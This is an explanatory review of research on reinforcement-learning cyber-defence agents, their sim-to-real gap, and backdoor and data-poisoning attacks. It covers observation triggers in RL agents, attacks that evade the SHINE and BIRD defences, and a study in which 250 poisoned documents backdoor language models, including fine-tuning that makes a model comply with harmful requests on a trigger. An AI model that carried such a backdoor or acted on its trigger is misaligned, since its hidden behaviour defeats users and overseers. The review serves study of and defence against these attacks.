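The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a simulator and a real network, which can make a trained agent fail in use. In the environments paper, Hicks and colleagues divide it into a virtualisation gap and a modelling gap. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network, users and attackers and the real ones. The modelling gap comes from representing that network as observations, actions, time steps and rewards. Even an exact copy of a company's network would still have a modelling gap, because somebody would have to decide what the agent sees and what counts as success.

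The main guidelines are practical:

- Start with the smallest problem that keeps the structure of the real one, and check it against real software before making it bigger.
- Train against attackers that vary their strategy. Simulate ordinary users as well, or the agent may learn to stop attacks by disrupting everyone's work.
- Build observations from the output of real monitoring tools. A bit that states whether a host is compromised is "magic" information that no real defender has.
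- Let actions take different amounts of time and overlap, and avoid fixed turns where possible.
- Block impossible actions, and make sure the agent can observe the effects of the possible ones.
- Keep the reward simple, and judge the agent by what happens to the network over several independent training runs.

The paper draws on a workshop where participants wrote answers on a shared whiteboard and discussed them, and the organisers then looked for recurring themes. This is a reasonable way to collect practical knowledge, especially about failures that people rarely publish. But it cannot show that an agent built on that knowledge will work on a real network, and the paper does not test this. The participants build reinforcement learning environments, so they were also unlikely to conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong tool.

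There is still little evidence on how well trained agents perform when moved to a different environment. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites success rates as low as 66% when agents move from a simulator to an emulated network, which runs real software on virtual machines. It instead trains agents in the emulated network from the start. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) moved attacking agents between simulators. Their performance did not drop when the two simulators were closely aligned, but in another case the win rate fell from 60.5% to 45.2%.

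*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful test of defenders. Agents trained in a simulator defended 37 virtual machines with simulated users against a two-hour automated attack. One trained agent consistently beat a hand-written policy, which stopped the attacker but caused heavy disruption by reacting to every alert. Training in a simulator can therefore transfer to a laboratory network, but five people with experience of log analysis did better still, and they handled false alarms better than any of the agents.

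### Is the learning algorithm the bottleneck?

Hicks and colleagues take the view that learning algorithms such as PPO are not the main bottleneck, and that the harder problem is how to formulate the defence task. *Beyond Rewards* provides a partial test, because the team repeated its experiments with DQN, another standard algorithm, which learns to estimate the value of each action. These are average ground truth scores in Yawning Titan with decoys:

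| Reward | PPO, all orders | DQN, all orders | PPO, random order | DQN, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 1.48 | 6.91 | 1.42 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 1.12 | 4.50 | 1.23 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 3.80 | 11.75 | 9.30 |
| Complex dense negative | 6.21 | 5.44 | 13.24 | 8.24 |

In random order, switching PPO from the dense negative to the sparse positive reward reduces the number of compromised machines by about 4.8, and then switching from PPO to DQN reduces it by another 5.5. With the dense negative reward, changing the algorithm reduces it by only about 2.5. The algorithm clearly matters, and its effect depends on the reward. In MiniCAGE, PPO did slightly better than DQN, and that gap was larger than the one between the sparse positive and standard rewards.

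The team mostly used default settings, so better tuning might narrow these differences, though it would also improve the learning method. Adding a constant to the sparse reward should not change the best policy, yet it badly disrupted PPO until the team separated two parts of its neural network. In CAGE 4, Dudman and Bull found that shaped rewards and waiting for actions to finish did not by themselves improve ordinary PPO agents.

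The claim is more convincing for real networks. No algorithm can learn about users the simulator leaves out or make up for observations that a real network never supplies. But the results above don't show that the algorithm is a solved problem, even in a simulator.

### Reinforcement learning or language models

According to Hicks and colleagues, reinforcement learning's unique advantage over agents built on pre-trained models, such as large language models, is that it does not depend on prior human knowledge.

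*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compared trained KEEP agents with language models in CAGE 4. Across several attackers, the KEEP team averaged -493, while a team using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini averaged -2,547.2. Against an attacker focused on disruption, the language models did worse than no defence. They were also about 104 times slower, not counting KEEP's training time.

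Reinforcement learning clearly won on this task, but the result is weak evidence about the two approaches in general. KEEP had trained on the reward used to judge the result, while Castro and colleagues deliberately did not tell the language models that a reward existed. Their prompt described restoring a machine as disruptive, which may be why the language model they examined avoided it. They ran only two games per scenario, and GPT-4o-mini was a small model, much weaker than newer ones. In mixed teams with one language model and four trained agents, the stronger o3-mini earned a better reward than GPT-4o-mini.

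Newer language-model defenders have moved away from such simulators. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) reports recovery times 23% shorter than those of its baselines, which were other language models. *BlueSTAR* (2026) describes a defender that needs no training and works directly on live test networks with industrial controllers. This avoids having to transfer a policy out of a simulator, but it does not show that the defender chooses better actions than a trained one would.

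Prior knowledge can help. The people in Nyberg and colleagues' test had it and got the best results. Mavroudis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) observe in *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* that the field has often benefited from custom learning methods that incorporate knowledge of the network. Hicks and colleagues may still be right that such knowledge carries assumptions an attacker can exploit. Testing that would require an attack unlike any in the simulator or the language model's training data, but Castro and colleagues' attackers all followed variations on a standard script.

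Hicks has also helped measure how well language models can attack flawed software. In *AI Cyber Risk Benchmark* (2024), Ristea, Mavroudis and Hicks gave six models the code containing each of 14 flaws planted in a version of the web server Nginx. The models had up to eight attempts to write an input that triggered each flaw. OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded on 11, and no other model managed more than three. The paper reports a success rate of 64.71% for o1-preview, which divides by 17, the number of flaws it gives for the original project. The models attempted only 14, so the rate should be about 79%. The benchmark was later renamed HonestCyberEval. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) notes that giving models the vulnerable code makes the task easier than a real attack.

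The two approaches can also work together. Hicks and colleagues suggest using language models to play more varied attackers and users in a simulator. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), a language model writes the reward used to train a defender. When the researchers requested a more proactive agent, the model produced a reward with a high incentive for placing decoys. They then requested a version that still included some penalty for decoys, so the relative weights in the reward again depended on a person's judgement.

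## Backdoors and poisoned training data

An attacker with access to an agent's training, software or finished model can deliberately mislead the agent, just as a badly chosen reward or a faulty simulator can by accident. Hicks has published on such attacks since 2024, first for agents trained by reinforcement learning and then for large language models.

### How a backdoor differs from an error

A defending agent may leave an intruder on a server by mistake, because nothing in its training resembled the attack. An attacker may also alter a sound agent's observations just enough to push it into a bad choice. With a backdoor, somebody has changed the agent's policy in advance. Vyas (2025), in *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, considers altered observations less severe than backdoors because they leave the policy unchanged.

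The trigger that activates a backdoor replaces a few values in what the agent observes and leaves the rest alone. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, write the altered observation as

s̃ = (1 − m)∘s + m∘Δ,

where *s* is the original observation, Δ holds the trigger's values, and *m* is a mask of zeros and ones that marks where they go. The symbol ∘ means multiplication entry by entry. In a video game, *s* is the screen and the trigger might be a small patch of it. For a network defender, the trigger could be an unusual combination of traffic readings.

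Normal testing can easily miss a backdoor. If a trigger turns up by chance in one game in a million, testing the agent on 1,000 games has about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. Even if it did appear, one bad game would barely change the average. A strange move is also weak evidence of a backdoor, because in reinforcement learning there is often no single correct action at a given step.

Backdoors are hard to find by inspecting a trained model. In an interview for ITSPmagazine's *Deep Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Mavroudis explained that a careful auditor can find a backdoor in source code, but a trained model holds it in neurons whose individual roles nobody knows. Many users also have no control over the training. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors* (2024), a Bentham's Gaze blog post about the same research, explains that many smaller organisations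 cannot afford to train these agents, so they depend on models from larger ones.

### Looking for triggers inside the network

The 2024 paper first shows that a defence Bharti and colleagues proposed in 2022 can be broken. The defence cleans each observation before the agent receives it. It learns from clean samples which patterns normally occur, then removes whatever does not fit. This worked in the Atari game Breakout when the trigger was a white square in the corner of the screen, where it looks out of place.

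Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis instead used a missing tile in Breakout's wall as the trigger. Missing tiles are common in the game, but its rules make this particular gap practically impossible. They call this an in-distribution trigger, meaning one that looks like ordinary data but almost never occurs naturally. The cleaning method left the trigger in place, and the agent's performance did not recover. The method also took several days to run, longer than training the agent.

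The team then looked for signs of the trigger inside the agent. They used a small grid world in which an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The trigger was a cross of lava squares, which made the backdoored agent walk into the lava. The team trained one clean agent and one backdoored agent with PPO, each on 60 million frames. In 1,000 games without the trigger, both scored about 95%, so an ordinary test would not have distinguished them.

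The trigger did show up in the network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce as it processes an observation. Several of the 256 neurons in the layer the team examined responded differently to the trigger than to the real goal, and the differences were statistically significant.

To build the detector, the team recorded how active 64 neurons were over 10,000 games without triggers. The detector counts how many activations in a new game fall into the lowest or highest 2% of that range, and raises an alarm if there are too many. A defender can build it without knowing anything about the trigger. The best version caught 92% of the games with a trigger and raised a false alarm in 3% of the others. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random triggered game as more suspicious than a random clean one, was 0.98, although the paper's introduction gives 0.96.

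With a 3% false alarm rate, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. If one game in 1,000 contained the trigger, the detector would raise about 31 alarms per 1,000 games, and 30 of them would be false. The results are also reported per game, so they do not show how often the alarm would come before the agent stepped into the lava.

The team picked the best version of the detector after seeing how well each one caught this trigger, which a real defender could not do. That probably matters little, because most versions had an AUC above 0.95. A bigger uncertainty is whether the unusual activations reflect the backdoor or just an unfamiliar layout, since lava crosses are rare. Running the detector on the clean agent would help to separate these explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

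### The Black Hat talk

Hicks was one of four speakers listed for the talk "Deep Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents" at Black Hat USA in August 2024. According to tl;dr sec's *Every AI Talk from BSidesLV and BlackHat USA 2024*, the others were Mavroudis, Vyas and Jamie Gawith, an electrical engineer at the University of Bath who works on nuclear fusion.

The abstract, reproduced in Thinkst's *Deep Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), promised demonstrations in simple settings and then in a simulation of KSTAR, a South Korean fusion reactor. It also promised methods for detecting backdoors in real time, so that operators could step in before any damage. Fusion is a natural example because the plasma is unstable and a controller has to react to dozens of sensors faster than a person could. Gawith told ITSPmagazine that learned controllers had begun to outperform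 other kinds. The abstract includes no measurements from the reactor simulation, so it gives little evidence of how well the attack or the detection worked there.

### Backdoors that need less access

Earlier attacks on these agents generally assumed that the attacker could interfere with training. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024), for example, studied an adversary who intercepts the training process. The attack in *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2020) succeeded by poisoning as little as 0.025% of the training data. But an outsider would first have to get into the developer's training system, which is difficult.

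Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, tested two attacks that require less. Hicks is one of the paper's five authors. The first attack, TrojanentRL, arrives in a compromised software component that a developer uses for training. The second, InfrectroRL, alters a finished model before the user receives it, without any access to the training data. The team compared both with TrojDRL and BadRL, another training-time attack, in six Atari games. These averages across the six games come from the paper's individual results:

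| Attack | What the attacker must reach | Normal score kept without trigger | Score lost with trigger | Attacker's chosen action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | Training code | 88.9% | 80.0% | 64.1% |
| BadRL | Training code | 89.5% | 90.2% | 89.9% |
| TrojanentRL | A software component | 92.1% | 80.1% | 63.1% |
| InfrectroRL | The finished model | 94.5% | 90.9% | 99.9% |

InfrectroRL did slightly better than BadRL on every average, despite the attacker's reduced access. TrojanentRL roughly matched TrojDRL but gave the attacker much less control than BadRL did. The backdoors were not always well hidden. In the game Q*bert, the InfrectroRL agent kept only 85% of its normal score even without the trigger, and a user who knew what score to expect might notice the drop.

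The team also tested two existing defences, SHINE and BIRD, on three of the games. In Pong, where scores run from -21 to 21, SHINE restored the TrojDRL agent to 20.9 but left the InfrectroRL agent at -20.4. In Breakout, SHINE brought the TrojDRL agent to 330 and the InfrectroRL agent to 5. BIRD gave similar results, except that one InfrectroRL run in Space Invaders reached 620, about what a clean agent scores. The average there was only 263.5, so BIRD mostly failed against InfrectroRL, but the claim that the attack "entirely bypasses" both defences is a little too strong.

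TrojanentRL's resistance to defences depends on the defender retraining with the same compromised component. Vyas and colleagues rightly argue that such retraining cannot remove the backdoor, since the component would insert it again, but a defender who suspects the component could replace it first. A digital signature from the original developer would reveal later changes to a model, although it would not help if the developer were the attacker. The paper recommends such integrity checks, along with records of where models come from and monitoring while they run.

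It also recommends activation analysis, the approach used by the 2024 detector, but does not test that detector against either new attack. In the thesis, Vyas leaves that test for future work, along with removing a backdoor once it has been detected. The thesis adds a third attack, which corrupts a clean model through memory faults while the model runs. The experiments simulated these faults rather than producing them in real hardware. The same five authors were preparing this work for publication.

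None of these experiments used a network-defence agent. Vyas mentions another team's basic backdoor in CAGE 2, but considers it unrealistic and notes that the team did not test it against the leading defences. Atari games let researchers compare attacks and defences directly. But a trigger on a network would have to pass through monitoring tools before the agent could observe it, and researchers cannot test that on a game screen.

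### The 250-document study

The Turing plans to build its next defending agents on large language models, which learn from web text that almost anyone can publish. Researchers had usually assumed that to poison a model, an attacker would need to control a fixed share of its training text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words and word fragments), that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length used in the study below. Larger models train on more text, so on this assumption they would be harder to poison.

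Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found otherwise. The UK AI Security Institute (a government research body), the Turing, the AI company Anthropic and others collaborated on the study. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they trained three models with each of 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, for a total of 72 models.

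The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured this with perplexity, which describes how unpredictable text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is about as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely options. The team counted the backdoor as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. With 250, it succeeded at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The 13-billion model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, but this did not protect it. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, so their share of its training data was

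420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%.

For the 600-million model trained on the standard amount, the share was 0.0035%.

Larger models learn more from each example, which might cancel out the effect of the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the text help to check this, because they vary the amount of clean data but not the model size. The number of poisoned documents still mattered most, at least over that fourfold range.

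The team also tested a different backdoor, which made an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. The number needed was nearly constant, but it rose when many of the examples fell into the same training step.

### Fine-tuning and harmful requests

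The fine-tuning experiments tested a more dangerous backdoor than one that produces gibberish. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, which developers use to make a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. The poisoned examples trained it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present.

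Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success. The model still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger and did about as well on standard tests as a model trained without poisoned data. The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through the company's public service.

This is the study's best evidence that the result extends to harmful behaviour, but an attacker would have to get examples into a developer's fine-tuning data, for instance by working for a contractor that supplies them. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know less about how feasible this is than about poisoning web pages.

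### Hicks's part and his public view

Hicks was one of four senior advisors, with Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, Yarin Gal of the AI Security Institute and Oxford, and Robert Kirk of the AI Security Institute. Others designed and ran the experiments. Javier Rando led the work on the 72 models, and Alexandra Souly did most of the language-switching and fine-tuning experiments. Ed Chapman made the Turing's largest contribution, working with Xander Davies on the experiments that led to the main hypothesis. Mavroudis and three Turing colleagues helped with design and analysis and ran some of the additional tests.

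Writing publicly about the study with Mavroudis, Hicks called the results "surprising and concerning" and said that 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles would be relatively easy to make. The results are surprising because they contradict the assumption behind earlier work. How concerning they are depends on whether the poisoned documents would reach a model's training data and whether the backdoor would survive the rest of training.

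### From 250 documents to a working attack

An attacker could easily write 250 Wikipedia articles. Volunteer editors remove nonsense, which makes it harder to keep the articles up, but a page only has to last until someone copies it into a dataset. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public training dataset. If the estimate is even roughly right, an attacker could realistically get 250 documents into a raw dataset.

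Data filters are a more serious obstacle. Developers usually remove low-quality and duplicated text before training, while the study put its poisoned documents straight into the training data. Those documents contained hundreds of random tokens, which a quality filter should be good at finding. If a filter caught 99% of them, the attacker would need to plant 25,000 documents to get 250 through, which would be much easier to notice. Fluent text would pass more easily, but the study does not show that 250 fluent documents could create a harmful behaviour during pretraining.

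The backdoor would then have to survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiments, at least 1,700 further steps of clean training weakened the backdoor, by an amount that depended on how the team had mixed in the poison. The team did not test whether its pretraining backdoors survive realistic safety training. Earlier results are mixed. One team found that gibberish backdoors survived two common kinds of fine-tuning, but its larger models had trained on less text than usual. Another found that backdoors lasted better in larger models, but it had not planted them during pretraining.

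The pattern held from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but leading models are far larger, and many developers now train on much more than 20 tokens per parameter. The pattern is a good reason to worry about bigger models, but it does not establish that 250 documents would be enough to backdoor them. Teaching a model a complicated behaviour, such as sabotaging one particular task as an agent, might also take more examples than teaching it to produce gibberish.

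The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* concludes cautiously that poisoning "may be easier than previously believed". Sackley goes further in a University of Southampton blog post, *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, comparing poisoned data to a leak in a water system and arguing that nobody can filter it out later. Training on clean data weakened the backdoor, which suggests that this view is too pessimistic, although it may not have removed the backdoor entirely.

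Sackley's broader case for tracking where training data comes from is stronger. If a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, a developer cannot rely on a huge dataset to dilute them and has to look for small groups of suspicious documents. Souly and colleagues point out that the defender has one advantage, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model.
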